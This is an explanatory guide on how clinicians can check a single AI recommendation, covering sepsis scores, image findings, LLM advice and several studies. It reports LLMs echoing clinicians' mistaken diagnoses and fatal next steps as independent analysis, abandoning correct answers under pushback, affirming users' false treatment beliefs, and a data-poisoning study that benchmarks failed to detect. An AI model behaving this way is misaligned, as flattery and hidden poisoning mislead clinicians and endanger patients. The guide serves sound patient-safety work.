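# How clinicians can check an AI recommendation before acting on it: assumptions, definitions, evidence and causal reasoning

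## What it means to appraise a single AI recommendation

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate risks, read medical images and answer clinical questions. An AI output is the score, marked image, diagnosis or written recommendation that such a system gives a clinician in one case. Output appraisal means checking that output for that patient before acting on it. The clinician treats the output as a provisional hypothesis, a claim that stays open to testing and may guide action only after it passes checks suited to the stakes.

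Clinicians need to appraise individual AI recommendations because their job has changed. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says that clinicians who once wrote a diagnosis or a patient message from scratch now accept, reject or revise a machine's version, which makes them the "final filter". That works only if they review well, and AHRQ warns that they don't always. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, gets worse under time pressure and heavy workload. Hospitals often bring in AI to relieve those pressures, so the clinicians it is meant to help have a reason to read its output less carefully.

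### Risk scores, image findings and written advice

One common risk score estimates the risk of sepsis, the life-threatening organ damage that can follow an infection. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, supplies a sepsis model to hundreds of US hospitals. The model's second version calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each adult patient every 15 minutes. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). A clinician can look up all of these in the chart but can't see how the model weighed them, because it adds up the results of many small decision trees instead of using a short list of points. Epic gives its customers access to the full account of the model's development, but this is more useful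 to a hospital's informatics team than to a doctor on a night shift.

The score itself is easy to misread. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found the threshold that would detect 60% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 20 would be above the threshold at Michigan but well below it at Emory.

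With an image finding, the clinician has more information to judge by. When a doctor passes a camera into the throat to examine the larynx, some systems can mark a suspicious lesion and classify it as benign or malignant. The doctor can look at the same picture and disagree, but cannot see which features led to the mark or which patients' images trained the system. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* (Kuo, 2025) gives an example from ear examinations. In ordinary practice, wax and debris often hide the part of the ear that matters, and if the training images included too few ears like that, the system may miss a cholesteatoma, a destructive growth of skin in the middle ear.

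Written advice comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in writing. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes a hypothetical second-year emergency medicine resident whose young patient has had several weeks of recurrent fevers, a recurrent rash and joint pains that move from place to place. The resident has little experience of such cases and may ask an LLM for possible diagnoses, a testing plan and initial treatments.

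How much the resident can see depends on the tool. OpenEvidence, which is popular in the United States, is a retrieval-augmented system, meaning an LLM that looks up documents and cites them in its answers. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) note in *OpenEvidence* that the tool accepts clinical questions and case details in everyday language, and that its chief executive promises sources for every query. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* reports that the tool now also grades the cited papers from A to D.

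Apart from the citations, the resident can see little of what produced the recommendation. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the companies selling specialized clinical LLMs do not publish their architectures, base models or training pipelines. The resident also can't tell how sure the model was. Hunton and colleagues point out that LLMs write in a confident tone even when their internal certainty is low, and may give a diagnosis without the alternatives. An LLM may answer the same question differently a second time, and its answer depends partly on how the clinician frames the case. It can also hallucinate, which means it produces false information that reads as plausible. A risk score can be badly wrong too, but it doesn't come with persuasive text.

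### How many clinicians use AI

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Its headline figure of 81% counts "awareness or use" of AI, combining the 72% who named at least one use in their practice with the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, and 27% had received no training in AI from any source.

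Usage logs show that written advice from AI has spread quickly among clinicians. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research on some 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. The platform had 355 active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, but the company did not fund the study.

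In those logs, about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, and 73% of anesthesiologists' queries fell outside anesthesiology. It makes sense for clinicians to look up what they know least about, but they are also least able to notice a wrong answer on those topics, a danger Hunton and colleagues call "blind leading the blind".

Use is somewhat lower worldwide. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that in Elsevier's survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, 49% used AI for work. In the same survey, 37% considered AI tools trustworthy, but only 19% of US clinicians did. Many clinicians are therefore acting on, or at least reading, outputs from systems they don't much trust, and they need a way to decide which ones to believe.

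### A good tool can be wrong about this patient

Tool appraisal means judging whether an AI system, or a study of it, is good enough to use. Regulators, hospitals and researchers do this with data from many patients whose outcomes they already know. Output appraisal means judging a single recommendation for one patient whose outcome nobody knows yet. A favorable verdict on the tool doesn't settle whether its recommendation is right for that patient, as a little arithmetic shows.

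Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. Kuo cites a pooled analysis of 15 studies in which AI systems that looked for laryngeal cancer on throat images had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 86%. Such systems would miss 22 of every 100 cancers and flag 14 of every 100 throats without cancer.

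Neither figure tells a clinician what to make of a flag that is already on the screen. For that the clinician needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the condition. It depends on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In Wong and colleagues' analysis of the sepsis model at the University of Michigan, 4.1% of hospital encounters met the criteria for sepsis, or 41 in every 1,000. With the cut-off set for 60% sensitivity, the model flags about 25 of those 41. Specificity at that cut-off was 83%, so the model also flags 17% of the 959 encounters without sepsis, or about 163. About 25 of the 188 flags are therefore correct, which is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 13%. Across the four health systems, the PPV ranged from 13% to 26%.

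Version 2 is a decent tool by the usual standards. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranks the patient with sepsis higher 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the site, and it beat version 1 on every measure at every site. But at that cut-off, roughly three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not go on to meet the criteria for sepsis. A clinician who concludes that a flagged patient is septic because the model is validated will usually be wrong.

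Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an alert because the software has a bad name. At the same sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of only 7% to 14%. That gives a hospital good grounds for replacing it, although more than 100 organizations were still running it in August 2025. But between one in 14 and one in seven of its flags was correct, so a doctor who ignores them will sometimes miss a patient with sepsis.

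Appraising a tool can also miss problems, and Kuo gives two examples. One laryngeal cancer system was 92.78% accurate on its developers' internal test but 85.79% accurate on outside data, so a clinician who has read only the internal result will expect too much. In the other example, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of an LLM's training data with vaccine misinformation, and the proportion of medically harmful answers rose by 4.8%. The altered models still performed about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so anyone who had approved the model on those benchmarks would have had no warning. This is a fair argument for checking the individual answer as well.

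### Questions that doctors already ask of studies

Clinicians can draw on evidence-based medicine, which has shaped medical training since the 1990s and teaches them to read research critically before they apply it. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, who teach residents at the Mayo Clinic, sum up its method as three concerns: validity, results and applicability. A doctor reading about a new drug asks whether the trial compared similar groups and followed them properly, how large and how certain the benefit was, and whether the patient is similar enough to the people in the trial to expect the same benefit.

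Those questions suit a published study because it has a methods section, named authors and a fixed text, and other experts have usually criticized it before it reaches the clinic. An answer that an LLM has just produced has none of this, and nobody else has read it. There may be no one result to examine, since the recommendation can blend several papers, a guideline and whatever the model absorbed in training. Unlike the reader of a journal article, the clinician also helped to shape the answer by how they phrased the question.

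The newer appraisal guides for AI mostly don't close this gap, because they are for appraising tools rather than single recommendations. Stephenson and colleagues cite a review that counted 46 instruments for evaluating clinical studies of AI, 16 of them designed for critical appraisal. They found far less to help a clinician appraise one LLM recommendation while a patient waits. Of the three traditional concerns, applicability carries over most easily, since it was always about the individual patient, and validity needs the most revision.

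### The four-part framework

Kuo, who works in the ear, nose and throat department of Taipei Veterans General Hospital, proposed a four-part framework in *Archives of Otorhinolaryngology-Head & Neck Surgery* at the end of 2025. Clinicians can use it to appraise a single AI recommendation. In premise verification (the assumption check), the clinician identifies what the output assumes about the patient, setting, time span and goals, and compares that with the case. In terminology precision (the definition check), the clinician specifies what a word like "improvement" measures, by what threshold, against what comparator and over what time. In power of evidence (the evidence check), the clinician confirms that the cited sources exist, support the claim and apply to the patient. In causal analysis (the causal check), the clinician works out whether the output shows that an action would change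 the outcome, or only that two things occur together.

Assumptions, definitions, evidence and causal reasoning need separate checks because a recommendation can pass three and fail the fourth. A recommendation for close surveillance after cancer treatment might cite a real trial accurately, define its terms and use sound causal reasoning, but still assume that the patient can travel to a distant hospital for repeated examinations. If the patient can't, the plan fails, and checking the references would not have revealed the problem.

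Kuo presents the checks as a cycle. A clinician who finds a contradiction in the causal reasoning goes back to the definitions or the evidence to find its source. Scrutiny varies with the risk. Decisions that involve irreversible interventions, major resources or long-term outcomes get the full set of checks, while administrative and educational tasks get a shorter review.

Both features draw heavily on the peer reviews, which the journal published with the article. One reviewer found the original version too linear and doubted that a busy clinic could carry out a deep causal analysis of every recommendation. Another wanted a triage step at the start, and wanted clinicians to argue against the output before adopting it, to guard against automation bias. Kuo revised the framework in response. The reviewer concerned about time also noticed that the draft gave the laryngeal system's loss of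 accuracy as about 14%, when the difference is 6.99 percentage points.

The framework is an untested narrative proposal, and the journal classes the article as "Perspective, Opinion, or Commentary". Kuo reports no trial in which clinicians applied the four checks to real or simulated cases, so the article contains no figures for how many errors the checks would catch, how often they would lead someone to reject good advice, or how long they would take. The examples come from one specialty, and many are from Kuo's own earlier research on cholesteatoma and related conditions. No one knows whether the checks would work as well in an intensive care unit or a family practice.

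The framework also seems to fit LLM advice better than it fits the other kinds of output. Kuo wants clinicians to require the AI to state its comparison, main outcome and sources, which an LLM can at least attempt to do. A sepsis score can't answer questions, so the clinician has to get the definition of sepsis and the local PPV from the hospital's documentation or from the people who maintain the software, preferably before the alert goes off.

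## Before reading the output: how much to check, and who reasons first

The four checks take time, and clinicians already leave some AI output unchecked. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* describes a survey of healthcare professionals who use generative AI to draft clinical documents. On average they verified 70% of the drafted content, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. The survey couldn't show whether they skipped the safe passages or trusted the tool. It helps to decide before reading which outputs to check closely, because a confident paragraph can make checking seem unnecessary.

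### How much to check

The *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care sets one standard for all AI outputs. Clinicians must always review them for accuracy and quality, and should investigate further when an output contradicts their clinical intuition. The second rule doesn't prompt further investigation when the clinician's intuition is wrong and the AI agrees with it.

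Other advice scales the amount of checking to the risk. In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) sort LLM tasks into three tiers by how much harm an error could do, whether clinicians could reverse the decision, and how much judgment a clinician needs to use the output safely. The lowest tier includes drafting teaching materials and discharge summaries, and the middle tier includes summarizing guidelines and preparing for ward rounds. The top tier includes drug doses, ventilator settings, triage and end-of-life decisions, for which they would use LLMs only in supervised research or pilots. The six authors agreed on the tiers through discussion and present them as a starting point for research.

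Tiering schemes for other settings look similar. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI in the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, puts case summaries at low risk and standard treatment recommendations for common cancers at moderate risk. *Risk-Stratified Governance for Clinical LLM Use* describes a framework with four tiers. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life-science researchers, also considers whether the user can verify the output independently and whether they know the field well enough to judge it. An output that the user can't evaluate goes to someone who can. That would apply to many surgeons who ask OpenEvidence about non-surgical topics.

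The three levels below are the author's synthesis of this tiering advice, and no study has tested them. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, whether the clinician could undo it, how much time there is, and how easily someone would notice the error later. The most worrying of these factors sets the level, so a recommendation still needs more than a quick look if an error in it would be reversible but go unnoticed for a year.

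| Level | When it applies | Example of a clinical task | What to do before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review | An error would do little harm, and the clinician would notice and correct it easily | Approving an AI draft of the note for a visit that has just ended | Read the whole draft against memory and the chart |
| Targeted check | An error could do moderate harm or go unnoticed for weeks, but there is time to correct it | Using an LLM's guideline summary to decide how often a stable patient needs blood tests | Check the assumptions and definitions, and open the guideline itself |
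| Full check | An error could cause severe or permanent harm, or nobody would notice it in time | Considering an LLM's advice to give a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke | Write down a view first, make all four checks, and consult an independent source or a second clinician |

When deciding how much to check, clinicians can easily forget to consider how soon someone would notice an error. Devanand and colleagues place discharge summaries in the lowest tier, where they expect people to detect errors readily. A reader would notice a garbled sentence, but might not notice that the summary left out a change to the dose of a blood thinner, because the family doctor who receives it may have no hospital chart to compare it with. The medication list therefore deserves a targeted check, even if the rest gets a quick review.

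Urgent decisions leave the least time for checking and are often the ones where a mistake does the most harm, so a shortage of time is a poor reason to choose a lower level of checking. In the stroke example, a doctor who can't finish the full check should follow the hospital's stroke protocol and leave the LLM's advice out of the decision. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* offers a shortened check of sources for busy clinics, but its last step relies on the AI to disclose the main limits of the evidence, such as which patients it doesn't cover.

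The level of checking also depends on what the clinician plans to do with the output. A sepsis alert that leads a nurse to repeat a patient's vital signs needs almost no checking, because repeating them is harmless. A doctor who wants to withhold antibiotics because the score is low should give that score a full check. Devanand and colleagues likewise argue that an LLM's answer may be acceptable in one setting but not in another.

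### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A clinician who reads the AI's diagnosis first may never seriously consider another. Forming a view before reading the output could help, but the best direct test of this order gives it only limited support.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Nearly all worked in internal medicine, and all used a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the AI and could read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. The 43 in the AI-second group first wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They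 then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised what they had written.

In both groups, the AI could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, with a critique of each. Graders scored each answer without knowing its source, using a 19-point scale that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

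The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%. Chance could easily explain the gap of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-second group had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's answer, and Everett and colleagues used that score as the baseline for working with ordinary resources. No separate group worked without AI throughout, so some of the gain from 75% to 82% may have come from taking a second look at the case.

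The AI alone did at least as well as the physicians who used it. Its average score in the paper's results section is 87%, which did not differ significantly from either group's score. The 90% in the abstract is probably the median, since the discussion gives a median of 89.5%. The written cases probably favored the AI, because they supplied the history, examination findings and test results that a doctor normally has to gather.

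The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect care. This result gives clinicians no reason to insist on reasoning first if they want the highest average score on similar cases.

That conclusion is tentative because the AI was usually right in this trial, so physicians who stayed close to its answer generally gained. Committing to an answer first should matter most when the AI is wrong. Experiments that make clinicians answer before showing them deliberately faulty advice test this more directly.

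The second reason is that the AI-second group may have received a worse second opinion. The instructions told the AI to disregard the physician's input, but its analysis apparently repeated some of the physician's ideas. In a random sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases and 3% of the AI-first cases.

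The trial therefore left out what may be the best arrangement, in which the physician writes down a view but doesn't show it to the AI. That would keep the physician's reasoning and the AI's analysis from influencing each other, and would give the physician something to compare with the AI's answer. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians consulted the AI, but fell in 12. A physician with no record of a first opinion would struggle to tell whether their answer had improved or worsened.

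Writing down a view need not take long, since one line can hold the most likely diagnosis, the most dangerous one to miss, and the next step. AI-second cases took an average of 688 seconds, against 631 for AI-first cases, and chance could explain that difference too. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. Spending an extra minute or so is reasonable for a treatment decision, though probably not for a routine note.

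Clinicians need slightly different habits for images and scores. A radiologist can read a scan before turning on the AI's marks, if the software allows it. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) on medical images describes risks whether the AI views the image first or second, so a department should know which role its tool plays. A sepsis alert arrives unprompted, so the clinician can't go first in the same way, but can still examine the patient and estimate the risk before opening the details of the score.

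### How a clinician's ideas get into the AI's answer

Some of the same researchers went on to study the repetition they had seen in the trial. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) call it content steering. The AI's answer absorbs the clinician's stated ideas, which then look like independent analysis. This is harder to spot than open agreement. If an LLM replies that the doctor is right, the doctor can suspect flattery, but a diagnosis in the middle of a ranked list doesn't show where it came from.

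Lopez and colleagues tested eight LLMs on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult cases along with the experts' reasoning. They used 21 variants of the LLMs, some of which differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. In one condition, the model received only the case. In another, it also received the expert's possible diagnoses and next steps, and was told to do its own analysis and not copy the clinician. They ran every case 20 times under each condition.

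When the model was given only the case, 65.8% of the runs shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list. When it was also given the list, 93.5% did. For next steps, the share with at least three in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Two competent analyses of the same patient will overlap anyway, so only the increases are evidence that the expert's input steered the model.

The researchers then made the clinician's reasoning misleading. In one case the correct diagnosis was pernicious anemia, in which the body can't absorb vitamin B12. They deleted it from the clinician's list and replaced the sensible tests with steps an inexperienced doctor might suggest, such as high-dose steroids or sending the patient home with iron tablets. Across the 21 variants, misleading input reduced the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points.

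Individual models varied widely around that average. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lost 29.8 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed, losing 0.7 points at its low reasoning setting and gaining 0.2 at its high one. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning but only 1.7 to 4.4 at its higher settings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the loss.

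The models also repeated dangerous advice. Doctors rated how much harm each bad next step could do, and Lopez and colleagues counted a step as repeated if it appeared in at least one of a model's 20 answers. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could cause death, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting. Even at the lower rate, a clinician could mistake a model's repetition of their own potentially fatal error for a second opinion.

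A model that rarely changes its answer can cause a different problem. In another experiment, a simulated clinician disputed the AI's diagnosis. When GPT-4o's diagnosis was correct, it switched to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5's reasoning variants did so only about 6% or 7% of the time, but when their diagnosis was wrong, they switched to the correct one in only about 27% of cases. For models that change their answers easily, Lopez and colleagues advise getting the AI's list before entering any human reasoning. They suggest treating models that rarely change their answers as a separate second opinion and not debating with them.

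These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the tools that clinicians use now. A hospital can test its tool by running old cases with known answers, each with and without a mistaken diagnosis in the prompt.

### Wording the question

Even a question that lists no diagnoses can suggest an answer. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) tested 14 LLMs on questions about 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 alternative ones. They wrote the questions in pairs that differed by only a few words, such as "effective" or "ineffective". They define validation bias as an LLM's tendency to affirm a user's mistaken belief about treatment instead of correcting it. In 1,272 conversations, 14.4% of responses were unsafe when the wording went against the medical evidence, compared with 5.1% when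 it agreed.

The study supports neutral wording, but its figures don't apply directly to clinicians. The questions imitated patients, and most of the critical failures came from requests to write promotional material, which a doctor has little reason to make. The effect was also strongest for alternative treatments, where responses were unsafe 15.4% of the time if the user promoted the treatment and 1.6% if the user questioned it. For standard treatments, which clinicians ask about far more often, responses were unsafe 13.4% of the time with skeptical wording and 8.7% with supportive wording, a difference that could be due to chance. Kouzy and colleagues also cite a study by Yun and colleagues that is closer to clinical use, in which positive and negative versions of a clinical question could lead LLMs to contradictory conclusions from the same evidence.

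The emergency medicine resident with the feverish patient could enter the same history, examination findings and test results and then ask either a leading or a neutral question. A leading question would be, "This is probably a lingering virus, so I can send her home without more tests, right?" A neutral one would be, "What could explain these findings, what counts for and against each possibility, and what tests, if any, does she need before going home?" The leading question supplies a diagnosis and a plan and asks the LLM to approve them. With the neutral question, the LLM can still answer that a virus is likely and no more tests are needed, but it has to reach that answer without the resident suggesting it first.

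Neutral wording leaves out an expert clinician's reasoning, which can improve the AI's output. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, adding the expert's reasoning raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 points, and every variant improved. This gain is almost four times the average loss from misleading input, which favors sharing but may not settle the question.

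But the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it. A clinician who already has the right diagnosis on a list gains little from reading it again. The models also put the correct diagnosis first more often, which could help an expert who has listed the right possibilities but hasn't chosen among them. But the expert's next steps may have revealed which diagnosis was correct. In the anemia case, they included a vitamin B12 test and a work-up for the stomach disease that causes pernicious anemia. Nobody knows how much of the 20.4-point improvement came from better reasoning.

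The clinician can avoid most of this problem by asking twice. The first question should contain all the relevant findings, since missing facts cause errors of their own, but no opinion. After saving the answer, the clinician can add the expert view in a second message and ask what counts against it. If the second answer moves toward that view, the clinician can compare it with the first.

Adding a statement of doubt makes the second message safer. Lopez and colleagues tested three ways of reducing steering in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first was a statement before the clinician's reasoning that began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case" and asked for an independent analysis. The second was system instructions that described the user as inexperienced and prone to mistakes, and the third was both together. With GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three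 methods recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the statement of doubt raised the share of runs with the correct diagnosis from 67.3% to 73.0%, slightly above the 70.5% with the case alone. None of the methods removed the benefit of good expert input.

Clinicians can easily use the statement because it needs no access to the system's settings, but it is much less reliable against the most dangerous advice. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without these methods, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them. A doctor who is considering a high-risk treatment should therefore leave that treatment out of the first question and see whether the AI suggests it unprompted.

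## Checking the assumptions: patient, setting, time span and goals

Any recommendation depends on unstated facts. Suppose a 12-year-old had surgery for a cholesteatoma five years ago, the ear has looked healthy ever since, and an LLM advises ending follow-up visits. The advice is reasonable only if the disease rarely returns after five years, the LLM knew which operation the child had, and the family could get an appointment quickly if the ear started to leak fluid. A clinician can find assumptions like these by completing the sentence "This is right for my patient only if..." several times.

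*Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* groups the assumptions behind AI advice into context, values, and implicit beliefs, such as those about cause and feasibility. The table below rearranges them into five groups because the clinician has to check each one in a different place.

| Assumption about | Question to ask | Where to find the answer | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | Did the tool's training data, or the studies it cites, include people like this one? | The tool's documentation, the hospital's informatics team, or the study's entry criteria | The patient has a feature, such as kidney disease, that kept people out of the data |
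| Missing facts | What did the system need to know that nobody entered? | The question as typed, compared with the chart | The advice changes when the clinician adds the fact |
| The setting | Can this patient get the care that the plan requires? | The patient, and whoever books local services | The plan depends on a scan, specialist or visit that is out of reach |
| The time span | Does the evidence cover the whole period in which harm could appear? | The length of follow-up in the cited study | The disease can return, or side effects can start, after the study ended |
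| The goals | Better at what, and for whom? | The patient, then the study's main outcome | The patient cares most about something the output ignores |

### The patient, the missing facts and the setting

Clinicians often treat people whom the research left out. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, cite registry studies of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in the bone marrow, in which about 40% of patients did not meet the entry criteria for the main trials behind their treatments. A mismatch between the patient and the people studied is therefore not enough reason to reject an AI recommendation, but it matters when it could change the benefit or harm.

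For example, the mismatch can lead an AI to recommend too much or too little care for children with a cleft palate. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* explains that these children often have fluid behind the eardrum, partly because the Eustachian tube, which drains the middle ear, works poorly. The tube usually improves after the age of six or seven, so an AI that ignores this might recommend surgery for a problem the child would outgrow. But these children also have 100 to 200 times the usual childhood risk of cholesteatoma, so an AI trained on other children might recommend too little follow-up.

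Missing facts are harder to spot, because the output reads just as well without them. If a clinician asks how to treat a cholesteatoma and doesn't mention the patient's severe heart failure, an LLM will probably recommend surgery under general anesthesia. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* suggests that regular minor cleaning of the ear may be safer for this patient, though surgery may be good advice for a healthier person. The clinician can catch the omission by comparing the typed question with the diagnoses, medications, allergies and kidney function in the chart, and can then add whatever is missing and ask again. Risk scores need a similar check, since some prediction models substitute a typical value for a laboratory test that nobody ordered.

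The patient is usually the best source on whether a plan is practical. Studies cited in *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* found that people with head and neck cancer were more likely to drop out of follow-up if they lived in remote areas, and less likely to complete intensive monitoring if they had few resources. The chart may have no information about transport, money or help at home, and asking the patient about them takes a minute or two.

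### The time span: cholesteatoma after five years

The advice about the 12-year-old assumes that five healthy years are enough. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* warns against that assumption, but two of its figures can't both be true of the same patients. It reports that doctors detect nearly 90% of recurrences within five years, and that they found 71.4% after more than ten.

The 71.4% comes from an earlier study by the framework's author. *How long is long enough to follow up children after cholesteatoma surgery?* (Kuo, Shiao and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 73 operations on 71 children, with an average follow-up of 15.4 years. Disease returned or persisted in seven ears, and in five of them (71.4%) doctors found it more than ten years after surgery. The percentage is correct, but it is based on only seven ears. The latest case was found at 17.2 years, so the recurrence at 24 years that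 the framework also mentions must come from another source.

The cumulative rate is more useful for deciding whether to end visits. Kuo and colleagues calculated it with the Kaplan-Meier method, which allows for children who leave follow-up early. It was 1.4% at five years, 3.1% at ten, 11.6% at 15 and 14.4% at 20. A child with a healthy ear at five years therefore still had about a 13% chance that disease would be found in the next 15 years. An estimate from seven ears could be well off, but it is a good reason for the clinic to keep seeing the child.

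A newer review with far more patients, *Evaluating long-term recurrence of cholesteatoma following primary surgery* (Handoko, Handoko and Wahyudi, 2026), combined 23 studies with 12,819 patients and found that recurrence rose from 7% at 12 months to 39% at 15 years. Some of that rise happens in the first five years, so it doesn't show how much disease returns later. The 15-year figure is more than three times the one from the 2012 study, and a doctor shouldn't quote either to a family as their child's own risk. To check the assumption, a clinician only needs to know that the risk continues after year five.

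### The goals: laser or open surgery for throat cancer

When an AI output describes one treatment as "better", it favors some outcomes over others. The clinician first checks whether those are the outcomes this patient wants (the assumption check), then how the study measured them (the definition check).

*Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* uses the example of early cancer of the hypopharynx, the part of the throat behind the voice box. Surgeons can remove it with a laser or by open surgery. In the study the framework cites, survival after three and five years was comparable, but 92% of laser patients kept their larynx, compared with 71% of open-surgery patients. Laser patients also had their breathing tube removed after 7 days instead of 11, had their feeding tube removed after 7 days instead of 16, and went home after 12 days instead of 22. An AI that compared the operations on survival alone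 would rate them about equal, which would do little to help a teacher who needs to speak all day choose between them.

The study is weaker evidence than the example suggests. It had only 53 patients, 25 with laser surgery and 28 with open surgery. Overall survival at three years was 79% with the laser and 64% with open surgery, but with so few patients that gap could be due to chance. "Comparable" therefore means that the study found no reliable difference, though a real one could exist. The difference in saving the larynx only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Open surgery also became less common during the study, so the laser patients had their operations later on average and may have benefited from other improvements in care.

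In this example, a patient who cares about survival has no reason to avoid the laser, and one who cares about speech has a reason to prefer it. Goals matter more when they conflict, as when a treatment might add months of life but leave the patient unable to swallow. "Better" can also mean better for the hospital, if the AI ranks treatments by length of stay or cost. The clinician has to ask the patient which outcome comes first, because reading the output more closely won't reveal it.

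### What physicians did when an assumption failed

Finding a failed assumption doesn't help if the clinician follows the advice anyway. Hussain and colleagues tested this with 32 physicians between January and April 2023. Each physician chose a treatment in 12 versions of one case, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma. The versions differed in his general fitness, kidney and lung disease, and the genetic risk of his cancer. The researchers called the two treatments red and blue and simulated all the results so that nobody would recognize a real drug or AI tool.

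The physicians received the information in tiers and chose again after each one:

- **Tier 1** gave the results of a randomized trial, which always favored red on survival and showed similar side effects for both treatments. A notice said whether the patient met the trial's entry criteria.
- **Tier 2** added a machine learning model's predictions for this particular patient.
- **Tier 3** described the model's accuracy and said whether its training data included similar patients.

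They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10 each time. This design separates the effect of the prediction from the effect of learning whether it applies.

In scenario K, the patient was too frail for the trial, and the model's training data included nobody with his kidney disease. After seeing the trial results, 25 physicians chose red and 7 chose blue. The model then predicted no survival benefit from red, and 23 physicians switched to blue. When they learned that the training data included no similar patients, only 3 changed their choice. Blue's total fell from 30 to 29, so two of the three must have gone back to red and the other moved to blue. The physicians had noticed the warning, since their average confidence fell from 6.4 to 5.5, but nearly all of them kept the treatment that the model had led them to.

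Scenario K was the extreme case. The same kind of warning changed 7 choices in scenario I, 6 in J and 9 in L. In J, the number of physicians choosing red rose from 21 to 28 after the prediction and fell to 22 after the warning, which almost canceled the model's influence. Across these four scenarios, physicians changed 25 of 128 choices (20%) at tier 3. In the other eight, where they learned that the training data did include similar patients, they changed 15 of 256 (6%), so physicians do respond to a failed assumption, but not consistently.

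One likely reason for the result in scenario K is that the physicians had no solid evidence to fall back on, since the trial didn't cover this patient either. Staying with blue was not clearly a mistake. The warning also came with accuracy figures of 0.91 and 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the six physicians the researchers later interviewed found the figures reassuring, and one of them treated the gap in the training data as "a disclaimer and not a big deal". That is poor reasoning, because high accuracy in other patients doesn't show that a model works for a kind of patient missing from its training data.

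The interviews produced a very different result. The six physicians worked through scenario K aloud with a researcher present. Five moved from red to blue when they saw the prediction, and four of those five went back to red after the warning. They had volunteered, had seen the case before, and may have wanted to look careful, so this is weak evidence. Still, copying what they did takes little effort. A clinician who wants to follow an output despite a failed assumption can first write one line explaining why the output still applies.

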